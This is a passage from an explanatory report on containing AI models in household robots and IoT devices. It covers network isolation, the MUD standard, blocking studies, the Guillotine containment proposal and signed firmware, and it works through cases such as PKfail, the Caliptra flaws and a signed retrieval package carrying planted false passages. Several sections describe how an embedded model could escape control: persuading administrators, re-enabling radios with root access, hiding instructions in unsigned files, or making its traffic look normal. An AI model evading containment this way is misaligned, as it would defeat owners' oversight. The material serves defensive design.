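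Operators made money from flooding attacks by selling them to other criminals or demanding payment from victims. The U.S. Justice Department attributes hundreds of thousands of attacks to the four botnets it disrupted in March, and in May it said that some of Kimwolf's victims had lost more than a million dollars. Customers who relayed their traffic through household connections used them to break into accounts, commit advertising fraud and copy large amounts of material from websites.

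Some of that copying was for AI projects. Websites often block an address that requests thousands of pages, so a company or contractor gathering training data may spread its requests through many home internet connections. This data gathering is the documented connection between these botnets and AI, and the AI itself runs on other machines.

In their statements, the Justice Department, the FBI and Google don't mention anyone running a large AI model on the hijacked devices. That doesn't prove nobody has tried, since investigators mainly describe the activities that led to complaints and charges. The omission is still meaningful evidence, because these operators were looking for ways to earn more from their devices, and Aisuru's operators changed their whole business to do so. Some earlier botnets of household devices did sell a kind of computing, and Herwig and colleagues mention cryptocurrency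 mining as one of their purposes. But mining consists of a huge number of separate guesses, so no device has to wait for another to finish.

Floods and relays are just as easy to divide among many devices. A flood of 30 terabits a second spread over 2 million devices is 15 megabits a second from each, which many home connections can manage. A relay needs very little memory or processing power, and if one box goes offline, the customer can switch to another. The machines' spread across the world is an advantage, because customers are paying for ordinary home IP addresses in many places.

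A large model is much harder to divide. It computes in layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before it. Suppose somebody tried to run a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about 500 GB even when compressed, on TV boxes with 1 GB of free memory each. The weights would fill 500 boxes. In the simplest arrangement, the data for every token would pass through all of them in turn. If each transfer between homes took 50 milliseconds, the transfers alone would take

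500 × 0.05 seconds = 25 seconds per token,

or about 3,500 tokens a day. The isolated Raspberry Pi described earlier could write about 225,000 a day with a much smaller model. Engineers could shorten the chain by dividing the work differently, but the layers would still have to run in order over connections far slower than those inside a data centre. Home routers would add to the delay, because they tend to block direct connections between the boxes and force traffic through a server.

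Boxes would also keep dropping out. If each one had the same chance of dropping out at any moment, Hajime's median of five hours would mean that boxes lasted about 7.2 hours on average. A chain of 500 such boxes would lose one roughly every 52 seconds, or about every two tokens. TV boxes with built-in malware probably last longer, since restarting them doesn't remove it, but their owners still switch them off. Spare boxes could replace the missing ones but wouldn't make the chain faster.

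These limits apply to one large model spread over many machines, not to a small model that fits on a single device. A botnet could in principle run a separate copy of a small model on every device with enough memory, but cheap cameras and TV boxes generally have little spare memory. A robot with 128 GB could hold a fairly large model on its own, but there are still few robots with that much memory, and even the 5,500 humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025 would make a tiny botnet compared with Kimwolf.

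## Cutting a device off from the network: a blocked vacuum, blocking studies and a military robot dog

Taking a hijacked TV box offline would have stopped it from relaying strangers' traffic, but it would also have stopped it from streaming television. Nearly every way of isolating a device involves a similar loss of function. The options range from moving the device to a guest network, which takes a few minutes, to removing its radios or battery.

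### Six grades of isolation

The table lists six grades, from the mildest to the strictest, and their effect on each of the four channels of reach.

| Grade | Remote servers | Local network | Short-range radio | Physical action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest network | Open | Closed to devices on the main network | Open | Open | Features that need a phone or speaker on the same network may fail |
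| Network segmentation | Open | Only the links that the owner permits | Open | Open | A more capable router, and someone to write the rules |
| Allow-list | Named servers only | Named devices only, if the rules cover local traffic | Open | Open | The device may fail when its maker changes servers |
| No internet | Closed, except over a mobile link | Open, unless the owner also segments the network | Open | Open | Remote AI, remote control and automatic updates |
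| Radios off | Closed, except over a cable | Closed, except over a cable | Closed | Open | The phone app and any wireless stop button |
| Physical disconnection | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open while the battery lasts | All of the above, and possibly the warranty |

A guest network is a second Wi-Fi network that many home routers can create for visitors. A robot on it can use the internet but normally can't contact the laptops on the main network. Segmentation also separates devices, but gives the owner more precise control over the connections between them. For example, the owner might let a phone open a connection to the robot but block the robot from opening one to the phone.

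A stricter grade does not necessarily include the milder ones. If an owner blocks a robot's internet access at the router but leaves the robot on the main network, it can still contact a laptop that is online. Blocking internet access is therefore much stronger when combined with segmentation.

The last two grades differ in whether software can undo them. An intruder or a model with root access can switch a disabled radio back on, but cannot restore a radio module that the owner has removed. Even without the module, the robot can move until it runs out of power.

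### Letting the maker write the allow-list

Writing an allow-list requires knowing which connections a device needs, and the manufacturer knows this best. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), published by the internet standards body IETF, describes a way for manufacturers to pass on that knowledge. It is based on the idea that a device with a narrow purpose needs few connections. A smart light bulb, for example, needs the server through which its phone app finds it, but it doesn't need a printer or a news site, so the network can block those without affecting the light.

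The standard, usually known as MUD or RFC 8520, works as follows:

1. When the device joins the network, it provides a web address for its description.
2. The nearest router or switch forwards the address to a program called the MUD manager.
3. The manager downloads the description from the maker's server and checks the maker's signature on it.
4. The manager may ask the person who runs the network to approve the device.
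5. It translates the description into rules for this particular network. For example, it replaces "devices from the same maker" with the addresses of those devices.
6. It installs the rules on the router or switch, which enforces them.
7. When the device disconnects, the manager removes the rules.

The rules block everything that the description does not permit, apart from the local services that look up internet names and set the clock. Because the router enforces them, they can hold even if the device's own software misbehaves. According to Lear and colleagues, MUD mainly protects the device from others, and how far it protects others from the device depends on how the network learns the description's web address and authenticates the device. Presumably the concern is that software able to choose the address could choose its own rules. One version of the standard puts the address in the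 certificate that identifies the device, which should make it harder to change.

MUD does not restrain the manufacturer, which writes, signs and hosts the description and can revise it. A maker that wants telemetry can list its telemetry server. It can also permit contact among all its own devices, which lets speakers play music together but could also help an infection spread among one maker's robots. The owner makes the final decision, because the descriptions are "not directives, but suggestions" and a manager may ignore any part of them, but few households would know which part to ignore.

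Robots are also a poor fit for the standard. Lear and colleagues exclude laptops and other general-purpose computers, along with devices that have few uses but communicate very broadly. A humanoid with a cloud chat service and video calling may well belong in the second group. Even a short list of allowed connections for a robot would usually include its maker's message broker, the kind of server through which one Shark vacuum could command others.

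Manufacturers have shown little interest. Lear and colleagues anticipated this, writing that developers have no reason to supply a description unless networks reject devices without one. Six years later, *Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway* (Palmese, Mandalari and colleagues, 2025) reported that manufacturers typically did not document how their devices use the network. Work on the standard still continues. *References to RFC 8520*, an index of documents that build on it, includes drafts on how a manufacturer may change a device's MUD address and on stronger assurances about the access a device requires.

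### Finding out by experiment

Without a description from the maker, an owner can block connections one at a time and see what breaks. Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *Blocking without Breaking*, automated this for 31 household devices, including cameras, kettles, smart speakers and televisions. Their software blocked one server, restarted the device, triggered its main function and checked the result. It checked that a camera streamed live video, for example, or that a speaker answered "What is the capital of Italy?" If the function still worked, the software kept the block and moved to the next server.

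Household devices sometimes fail for no evident reason, and the automatic checks could be wrong up to 20% of the time. The software therefore ran each test at least ten times and accepted a result only if 80% of the runs agreed. If errors are independent, the chance that at least eight of ten runs are wrong is

45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.000078,

or about one in 13,000.

The devices contacted 119 servers or groups of servers, 62 of which were unnecessary for the main function. Sixteen of the 31 devices contacted at least one unnecessary server. All the third-party servers, such as those of advertisers, were unnecessary, and so were some of the makers' own. Many of the unnecessary ones had names that suggested logging or diagnostics, but encryption kept Mandalari and colleagues from seeing what the devices sent.

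They then blocked all the unnecessary servers for a week and ran each device's main function once a day. All 217 attempts succeeded. But the blocks had to be specific to each device, because two servers that one device did not need were essential to another.

Palmese and colleagues later used a similar procedure on eight devices and recorded their traffic for four months. The table compares five kinds of device that both studies tested, though not always the same model.

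| Device | 2021: servers needed / not needed | 2025: servers needed / not needed | 2025: share of traffic not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo Dot (third generation) | 3 / 7 | 2 / 48 | 92.6% |
| Yi camera | 3 / 2 | 1 / 36 | 91.6% |
| Roku TV device | 2 / 8 | 1 / 120 | 81.1% |
| TP-Link plug | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 0.9% |
| TP-Link bulb | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 2.6% |
| All devices tested | 57 / 62 | 11 / 255 | – |

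Differences in method may explain some of the large rise in unnecessary servers. In 2021 the researchers merged servers with similar names, which lowered the server count. They also measured traffic while a device was performing a function, and found that very little of it was unnecessary. The 2025 recordings included long idle periods, when a speaker isn't answering questions but still contacts its manufacturer. In both studies, devices needed fewer than two servers each on average.

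That is encouraging for allow-lists, because a short list is easier to write and check. Mandalari and colleagues nevertheless recommend a deny-list for most homes, which blocks the servers known to be unnecessary and permits the rest. The device then keeps working if its maker adds a server it needs. They would use allow-lists where security matters more than convenience. A deny-list is of little use for containing a model, since the model could contact servers that no researcher had seen the device use.

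The two studies differ on how long such lists stay accurate. Mandalari and colleagues found no change in the needed or unnecessary servers between May and October 2020. Palmese and colleagues consider predefined lists often incomplete or outdated, so they trained a program to recognise unnecessary connections from the size and timing of packets. It was almost perfectly accurate on their devices. When they trained it on only the first 30 days of traffic, it still scored above 90% over the next three months. All eight devices had contributed to the training data, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would work on an unfamiliar brand.

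Such a program would free owners from maintaining lists, but it is a weaker barrier than an allow-list against a capable model. It checks whether traffic looks normal, and a model that controlled a device's traffic might be able to make it look normal. An allow-list blocks traffic to any unlisted server, even if that traffic looks normal.

Automatic blocking can also cause harm when it blocks a device by mistake. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) describes a filter for a cheap home gateway, meant to work alongside segmentation and firewall rules. It warns that a false alarm in a hospital or a door-entry system could interrupt care or lock people out, and suggests that an alert, a slower connection or a human decision may be safer there than an immediate block. The same applies to a robot that depends on a remote operator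 while carrying something down the stairs.

### The iLife vacuum

Mandalari and colleagues also foresaw that blocking could fail if a manufacturer made a device shut down its functions whenever it couldn't reach one of its servers, even one it didn't need. They knew of no simple defence. Something like this may have happened to an engineer named Harishankar, whose story appeared in the technology press in 2025.

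Harishankar monitored the traffic from his iLife A11, a $300 robot vacuum, and noticed it constantly sending logs and telemetry to its maker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, he blocked the telemetry servers on his home network but left the update servers open. The vacuum worked for a while and then would not turn on. Technicians at the service centre found nothing wrong with it. It ran for a few days back at his home, then failed again. This happened several times, until the centre told him the warranty had expired.

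He then took the vacuum apart. Anyone who connected to its debugging interface could get root access without a password. It was building a 3D map of his home, and 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* adds that it had sent his Wi-Fi credentials to the maker unencrypted. The vacuum also contained software that let the maker run any command on it remotely. Harishankar found a shutdown command in the vacuum's logs, timestamped at the moment the machine had stopped working. He reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, and it ran.

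He inferred that the manufacturer had sent the command in response to his block, but left open whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement". The pattern of failures supports a link to the block, because the vacuum worked after technicians reset its firmware and put it on an open network, then failed again at his home. But the log entry, as the two outlets describe it, records only when the command ran. A rule that automatically disables any vacuum that stops reporting would leave the same entry, and a company might adopt such a rule for safety or to save money. Neither outlet includes a reply from iLife. 80 Level notes that the company had disclosed the mapping on its product page, but not its ability to disable the machine.

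Harishankar also warned that vacuums from Xiaomi, Wyze, Viomi and Proscenic might behave the same way. He based the warning on the hardware they share with the A11, and neither outlet mentions a test of those models.

He eventually got the vacuum to run entirely under local control, using some custom hardware and his own scripts. This is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's suggestion that the A11 sends its data away because its own chip is too weak to process it, unless the added hardware took over much of the work. If the chip was strong enough, there was no technical reason for the vacuum to stop working when it lost access to its telemetry servers.

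The case also shows the weakness of a partial block. Harishankar had left some of the maker's servers reachable, so a command could still have reached the vacuum from outside. Blocking everything would have closed that route but would not have disabled a check built into the vacuum's own software.

### What devices learn from their neighbours

Blocking internet access does not block the second channel, the local network, which household devices use more than their owners might expect. *In the Room Where It Happens*, a 2023 study by Girish, Hu and colleagues, recorded traffic from 93 devices in a laboratory resembling a studio flat, first for five days with nobody in the room and then during 7,191 interactions such as voice commands. Forty-three of the devices contacted at least one other device directly.

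Devices also broadcast their presence and respond to discovery requests from other devices. Amazon's Echo speakers searched the whole local network every day, and every device they queried individually replied. Two-thirds of the devices revealed a name. Some names contained the model, and others contained text the owner had entered, which could be a person's name or a room. Products from TP-Link, a maker of smart plugs and bulbs, disclosed the home's latitude and longitude in readable form and accepted commands from other devices on the network without authentication.

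A model embedded in a robot could therefore find out, without breaking into anything, which other devices are in a home, which of them run outdated software and possibly where the house is. A guest network or segmentation would hide most of this from the robot. But nearly half of the devices in the laboratory contacted others, often so that products could work together. Separating them all would probably break some features, such as sending a video from a tablet to the television. Separating only the robot would be less disruptive, unless its job includes operating the other appliances.

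Girish and colleagues tested 2,335 Android apps with the same devices and found that some collected information about the local network and sent it to remote servers. About 6% used one common method of discovering nearby devices, and 4% used another. So even if an owner takes a camera offline, a phone app can still report that the camera exists. Data can also travel from the internet through a phone to a robot that has never been online, as it did with the Go2's phone app.

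### A robot dog with its own Wi-Fi

Some robots create their own local network. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged robot dog that armed forces and security teams use, and they have obvious reasons to keep it off the public internet. They can connect to it through its internal Wi-Fi network. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* described three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app.

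| Missing safeguard | What someone on the robot's network could do | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Watch the cameras, steer the robot, manage its sensors and use its emergency stop | 8.7 |
| Checks on who may join a session | Use an altered app to watch and partly control the robot alongside its operator, unnoticed | 7.7 |
| Cryptographic protection of messages | Disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control | 8.7 |

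Cutting the robot's internet access would not have closed any of these routes, because the intruder connects directly to the robot. In INCIBE's account, the intruder has already joined the Wi-Fi, so the practical danger depends on how well an operator protects access to that network. The usual remedy, stricter router rules, is also harder to apply when the robot provides the network, because there may be no separate router and any barrier has to be part of the robot.

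INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already announced three flaws in an earlier version of the Vision 60, one of them critical. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), a database entry for one of those flaws, notes that people can connect to the robot remotely by Wi-Fi or 4G, so keeping it off the building's network may not keep it offline.

INCIBE knew of no fix for the newer flaws when it published them, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported on 4 December that the advisory still listed none. The third flaw is especially a problem for containment because an operator who relies on a wireless command to stop the robot could lose that command when it is needed. The last-resort way to stop the robot therefore has to work without that link.

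### Physical cut-offs

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for data centres, takes physical cut-offs further than any robot maker has. It describes a system with six levels of isolation, designed to hold a model that might try to escape, whether by accident or out of malice. Nobody has tested the design against a capable model. The right-hand column below is an interpretation rather than part of the proposal.

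| Level | In the data centre | Nearest equivalent on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its approved connections under supervision | Normal work behind an allow-list |
| Probation | Supervisors restrict or record more of what it does | Fewer servers, lower speed, more logging |
| Severed | The model loses every connection, but its processors stay on for inspection | Radios and motors off, computer on |
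| Offline | Switches disconnect network and power cables, reversibly | Battery and radio modules out |
| Decapitation | Switches damage the cables, so that someone has to replace them | Permanent removal of the radios |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines | None that is sensible in a home |

Guillotine's division between processors is the part that carries over best to robots. The model runs on processors with no direct access to the network or other equipment. It has to send each request to a separate supervising processor, whose memory it cannot read. Most humanoids already contain several computers, so a maker could add a small one that alone controls the power to the radios and motors. The separation would have to be stricter than on Unitree's G1, where a flaw in the chat service exposed the computer that moves the legs.

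Cutting cables works poorly on a robot compared with a data centre, which stays in one place and draws its power from outside. A robot has few cables to cut, can leave the room and carries its own battery, so switching off the household's electricity would not stop it. An effective switch would have to interrupt the battery circuit. Somebody would have to get close enough to a moving machine to press it, or use a remote control with a receiver that the robot's main computer cannot influence. A robot with hands might also be able to reach its own switch, so a removable key would be safer than a button. A humanoid falls over if it suddenly loses power, so it would first need to sit or lie down under the control of something other than the model.

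Guillotine also uses heartbeats, regular signals between the supervising processors and the administrators' console. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. On a robot, this would have the advantage of stopping a machine that wandered out of range. But anyone who interrupted the signal could also stop the robot, and heartbeats would require a radio link, so an owner could not use them with every radio switched off.

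Mickens and colleagues expect that a model might persuade some of its administrators, so they require seven administrators, with five votes needed to relax the isolation and three to tighten it. A model that persuaded four of them would still be one vote short of relaxing the isolation, and the other three could still tighten it. A household can't assemble seven administrators, but it could adopt the same bias towards safety by letting anyone in the home stop the robot and only the owner restart it.

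Finally, a Guillotine system identifies itself to every computer it contacts and refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, so that models cannot combine to improve one another. MUD, by contrast, has a ready-made rule that allows contact among devices from the same manufacturer. An owner with two robots could follow Guillotine's example by putting each on its own network segment, though this would not stop them from communicating over Bluetooth.

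### Isolation and repairs

Isolating a device can also easily cut it off from security fixes, as the blocking studies show. Judging by its name, one of the servers that Mandalari and colleagues found unnecessary for a Samsung hub provides firmware updates. A smart hub can switch on a lamp today without updates, so a test of its main function cannot detect that it needs them. Lear and colleagues also warn that MUD can never replace security fixes, although they expect it to help protect devices whose makers no longer issue any.

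The danger of a missed security update depends on who can still reach the flaw. A robot with all its radios off and no cable attached can keep a Bluetooth flaw for years without much danger from strangers. The worst combination, as with Unitree's robots, is having no internet access while the radios are still on. The owner would do better to turn the radios off too, or to let updates through.

Mandalari and colleagues suggest restarting the device from time to time and lifting the blocks for a set period so that it can fetch an update. During that time, the maker can also collect telemetry and send commands. A narrower option is to allow connections only to the update server, but Harishankar did roughly that, and his vacuum still stopped working. If the maker offers updates as files, installing them that way avoids both problems. No fix has been published for the Vision 60's newer flaws,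 so blocking the robot's network access does not yet make it miss one.

The objection is stronger when the concern is the model itself, because an embedded model is already on the device and doesn't need a connection to exploit a flaw, as a stranger would. If an unpatched flaw let the model gain root access, it could switch the radios back on and undo any isolation that relies on the robot's own settings. Blocking the robot at a separate router would still work, as would removing the radio hardware.

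## Signed firmware: Boston Dynamics' Spot, the PKfail keys and a flaw in Caliptra

An intruder or a model with root access could replace a robot's software as well as change its settings, and the replacement would survive every restart. Makers guard against this with signed firmware and secure boot, a start-up process in which the device checks each piece of software for a valid signature before running it.

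### From the maker's key to a running robot

Designs differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. The maker finishes a version of the firmware and computes its hash, a fairly short number that depends on every byte of the file.
2. The maker signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and sends out the signature with the firmware.
3. At the factory, the maker fixes the matching public key, or a hash of it, in the device's hardware, where software can't change it.
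4. When the device starts, a small program built permanently into the chip computes the hash of the next program and uses the public key to check the signature. It runs the next program only if the two agree.
5. That program checks the one after it in the same way, and so on until the operating system is running.

Nothing checks the program built into the chip, so the hardware has to protect it. Engineers call this starting point the root of trust.

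A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the firmware is four bytes long (12, 7, 20 and 31), and the hash is the remainder when their sum is divided by 33. The sum is 70, so the hash is 4. The maker uses RSA, a common signature method, with 7 as its private key and the pair 3 and 33 as its public key. It computes

signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The device reverses this with the public key:

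16³ mod 33 = 4.

This matches the hash, so the firmware runs. If an intruder then changes the third byte from 20 to 21, the sum becomes 71 and the hash becomes 5. The signature still gives 4, so start-up stops. To get past the check, the intruder would need a signature for 5, which can't be made without the private key.

With numbers this small, a forger could easily work out the private key, or change two bytes so that the sum stayed the same. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, and with a real hash function, finding a second file with the same hash is impractical. The widely used SHA-256 function gives "hello" a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" one beginning 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit.

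### Old versions, and proof for a distant computer

Firmware signatures don't normally expire, which is a problem when someone finds a flaw in the firmware. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found one in EDK II, open-source code that many manufacturers use in the firmware that starts a computer. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), Google's researchers used the flaw to get past secure boot in laboratory tests. EDK II's developers fixed the code on 15 October, and the server maker HPE had its first fixed firmware about four weeks later. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported that updates were still rolling out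 in December.

Even after the update arrives, the flawed versions still have valid signatures. An intruder who could reinstall one would bring the flaw back. Rollback protection prevents this by adding a condition:

accept(firmware) = valid signature AND version ≥ lowest permitted version.

The device stores the lowest permitted firmware version in a counter that can only increase, and the maker raises it after fixing a serious flaw. But this also prevents an owner who dislikes the new version from returning to the old one.

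Secure boot makes a device check itself. Attestation lets it prove to another computer what software it has started. As each program loads, a security chip adds the program's hash to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program).

A later program can't erase an earlier entry, because each value depends on all the ones before it. The other computer then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number keeps an intruder from replaying an old answer. Finally, the other computer compares the record with the one approved software would produce.

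Attestation lets other systems reject a device running altered software, though it doesn't stop that software from running. For example, a message broker could refuse a connection from a robot that can't prove it is running approved firmware. A robot without internet access can't attest to its maker's server, but it could attest to a hub in the owner's home.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that the file has not changed since.

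A valid signature does not prove that software is free of flaws or that it behaves well. Makers signed the faulty EDK II code for years, and every copy passed the signature check. A maker can also sign a hidden surveillance program as easily as a repair.

It also can't prove that nothing has changed in memory since start-up. Secure boot checks a program as it loads from storage into memory, but an intruder may alter the running copy later. Mirai ran in memory and disappeared when the owner restarted the device. Attackers may also be able to change memory through the hardware. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) described an attack on the hardware beneath major AI models that made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. If such an attack changed only the weights in memory, the stored copy would still match its signature.

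For containment, the main benefit of secure boot is that switching the robot off and on again brings back the software its maker signed, whatever a model or an intruder did to the programs in memory. This benefit depends on how much of the robot's software the signature covers.

### Spot

Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) describes the use of secure boot in Spot, the company's robot dog, and the Site Hub, a server that works with it. Boston Dynamics controls the keys that authenticate the executable software, and the system stops operating if it detects that an executable has changed. Only an update signed by the company can modify this software, and the device checks the signature before installing it.

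Hashing an entire disk whenever a robot starts would be slow, so engineers usually use a hash tree. They divide the disk into blocks, hash each block, group the hashes, hash each group, and repeat until one hash remains, which the maker signs. A 4 GB disk has about a million blocks of 4 KB. If each group contains 128 hashes, the robot can check any block by computing four hashes instead of a million. It can also check blocks as it reads them, long after start-up. The white paper describes a system that detects a changed executable and then stops, which is consistent with this method.

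Boston Dynamics says in a white paper that its controls ensure "all software running on the robot or the server originates from us". That is too broad for the server, called the Site Hub, because customers' administrators can install their own programs, called Extensions, on it. According to the white paper, the signature check doesn't cover Extensions. The Site Hub stores them encrypted instead, and Spot's settings are encrypted too, which the company says prevents tampering.

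Encryption helps against a thief who removes the disk. It helps less against a program already running with root access, because the system has to decrypt its files to use them. Such a program could probably change a setting and let the system encrypt the new version. A signature made with a key kept at the maker's offices would expose that change, but a maker can't sign settings that the customer is meant to choose.

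Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) describes another useful protection, in the company's warehouse robot. The key to Stretch's disk is tied to a security chip, which withholds it if secure boot fails. An intruder who altered the start-up software could not then read the stored data. Stretch's network services also identify themselves with certificates that trace back to a private certificate authority, whose own key is kept in protected hardware.

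Nearly all of this evidence about Spot comes from its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics. Sabouri, who reported that each Spot robot has its own keys, compared robots using public documents and warns that the actual products may differ. The documented design is sound, but these documents aren't enough to confirm that the company built Spot that way.

### Test keys in real products

A signature proves only that software was signed with a particular private key. If strangers have a copy of that key, their software passes the same check as the maker's. PKfail, which the security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024, was a failure of this kind on a very large scale.

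Personal computers and many industrial machines have a platform key at the top of their secure boot system. Whoever holds the private half can change the lists of signers that the machine accepts and rejects. American Megatrends International (AMI), a large supplier of start-up firmware, gave device makers a sample platform key for testing, labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The makers were supposed to replace it with their own, but many sold products that still used a test key. The private half of one such key had leaked onto the internet.

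Binarly found test keys in hundreds of models from well-known brands, in firmware released between 2012 and 2024. By September 2024, people had submitted 10,095 different firmware files to its free online checking tool, and 791 of them, about 8%, contained a test key. The share among all machines could be higher or lower, since people chose which files to submit. The affected products included laptops, medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

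An intruder generally needed administrator access to a machine to use the leaked key. With both, the intruder could install software that ran before the operating system and survived its reinstallation, which secure boot is meant to prevent. Owners had little reason to suspect anything, because their computers correctly showed that secure boot was on.

PKfail happened because makers skipped a step at the factory, though the cryptography itself worked. A robot's owner usually can't tell from the outside whether its maker took that step. Separate keys for each product line would have limited the damage, as separate Bluetooth keys later did for Unitree. Affected makers could replace the key through a firmware update.

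### Weights, settings and downloaded data

Secure boot usually covers the operating system and the manufacturer's own programs. A robot's behaviour also depends on its model weights, settings, maps, record of past conversations and downloaded reference material. These are often left unsigned for practical reasons.

Model weights are so large that checking them causes an awkward delay at every start. A computer that hashes 500 MB a second would need 28 seconds to check the 14 GB of an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model. Makers also like to replace a model without rebuilding the firmware around it. If a robot adjusts its weights as it learns, the original signature no longer matches them. Settings and memories differ in every home, so the maker can't sign them in advance.

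This gap makes a restart less dependable. A model that could write to an unsigned file could store instructions there and read them after the next restart, perhaps even after somebody reinstalled the firmware. Nobody has reported a household robot doing this, but Azdoufal's changes to the Eiliko toy's stored memory showed how much such data matters. To reset a robot fully, an owner would have to erase its memories and settings as well as restart it.

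Model signing extends the protection to weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for it in 2025. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, in a manifest and signs it. Anyone who loads the model can recompute the hashes and see whether a file has changed or gone missing. The signature is a separate file, so the model doesn't have to change. Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key, a company certificate or an online identity.

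A robot would need to check the model's signature as part of its start-up chain. An intruder can't quietly swap the model if the program that loads it is itself signed and refuses weights that fail the check. Checking only when the owner downloads the file doesn't protect against later changes. Model signing also can't establish what a model has learned. People can read signed source code, at least in principle, but nobody can tell how a model will act by reading its billions of weights.

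Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested similar protection for downloaded data on their isolated Raspberry Pi. The signature on their data package covered a manifest of hashes, and the device rejected the package when the researchers altered a passage or edited the manifest. Checking took about 4.4 milliseconds, while building the search index for the passages on the device took nearly 29 minutes, so the time it takes to check is no reason to leave this kind of data unsigned.

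They then tried nine kinds of attack on the update process. A checker that verified only the signature and the hashes let six through. A stricter one that also used other information in the manifest rejected those six.

| Check | What the device refuses |
|---|---|
| Signature and hashes | A package that somebody has altered, or one from an unknown signer |
| List of withdrawn keys | A package signed with a key that the publisher no longer trusts |
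| Sequence number | A package older than the installed one |
| Expiry date | A package past its date, according to the device's clock |
| Compatibility | A package made for different search software |

The expiry check is awkward for an isolated device, which has to rely on its own clock. The researchers' first version of the stricter checker could accept a package signed with a withdrawn key. They found the mistake during review, fixed it and reran all the tests. Professional developers of signature checks make the same kind of mistake, so a device can list all the right safeguards in its specifications and still accept a package it should reject.

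In the last test, the package had a genuine signature but false contents. The researchers chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly, wrote five misleading passages for each, and signed the new package with the publisher's own key. The package passed every check. The model got none of the 30 questions right, and in 14 cases it gave the false answer the researchers had planted. Thirteen of those 14 answers also passed later checks, because these compared the answers with the retrieved passages, which were themselves wrong.

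The test used few questions and only one model, but its main result hardly depends on the numbers. A signature makes a publisher answerable for what it sends out, but somebody still has to judge the contents. That is at least possible with passages of text, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis say people can audit, unlike full model weights.

### A flaw in the root of trust

All these checks depend on the hardware that begins the chain. Caliptra is an open-source design for that part of a chip, and its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a root of trust for processors in cloud data centres. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), an outside audit that Microsoft paid for, lists protecting the integrity of a chip's changeable code and authorising firmware updates among Caliptra's main purposes. Caliptra also gives each chip an identity that other components can rely on. It isn't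 a robot part, but a robot's security chip has to do much the same work.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) describes how the company used its models to look for logic bugs, in which software breaks one of its own unwritten rules without crashing. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) lists Caliptra among the projects where the company found new ones. Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026), a Russian news report, identifies the Caliptra flaw as CVE-2026-11835. If so, it was already public when Anthropic wrote about it, because Caliptra's developers had released a description in early August.

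NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in Caliptra, which checked firmware before loading it but didn't ensure that the firmware stayed the same between the check and the load. An intruder could exploit this to run altered firmware despite secure boot, while attestation still reported the hash of the original.

The false report is the more troubling part because a remote computer checking the chip's firmware would have received a fresh, validly signed answer that was wrong. Attestation is meant for cases where secure boot may have failed, but this one flaw defeated both. An owner would need evidence from outside the chip, such as the device's network traffic, to check the firmware independently.

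The flaw was hard to exploit because an intruder first had to control the firmware of another component on the same chip. Even a program with root access to the operating system would not necessarily have had that control. Caliptra's developers rated the flaw's severity at 5.6 out of 10.

Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026) lists versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of the affected code as vulnerable and version 2.1.2 as repaired. The code belongs to Caliptra's read-only memory, which a manufacturer normally builds into the chip. This permanence protects the root of trust from intruders, but it also means that a chip that left the factory with a vulnerable version probably can't receive the repaired one through an update. Designers of new chips can adopt version 2.1.2.

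Caliptra had another such flaw that year. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes an error, published in June, that could let firmware bypass Caliptra's check during an update. Its severity was 7.2, and the entry credits NVIDIA. This one was in updatable firmware, and fixed versions exist.

Caliptra's two flaws in a year show how quickly an audit goes out of date. NCC Group examined version 0.9 in August and September 2023, long before the versions with these errors existed. The flaws don't show that Caliptra is worse than its rivals. Its design is public, so companies that didn't write a given piece of code can examine it, and closed designs may contain similar errors that no outsider has had the chance to find.

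### Owners locked out of their own machines

The strongest complaint about signed firmware comes from owners, who can't install their own software fixes on a device that runs only what its maker has signed. Harishankar got his disabled vacuum working again because he could access its software. Moxie's owners could move to a hub in the home only because Embodied sent out one last update before closing. Both fixes might have been impossible if the devices had enforced strict signing and their makers had already shut down.

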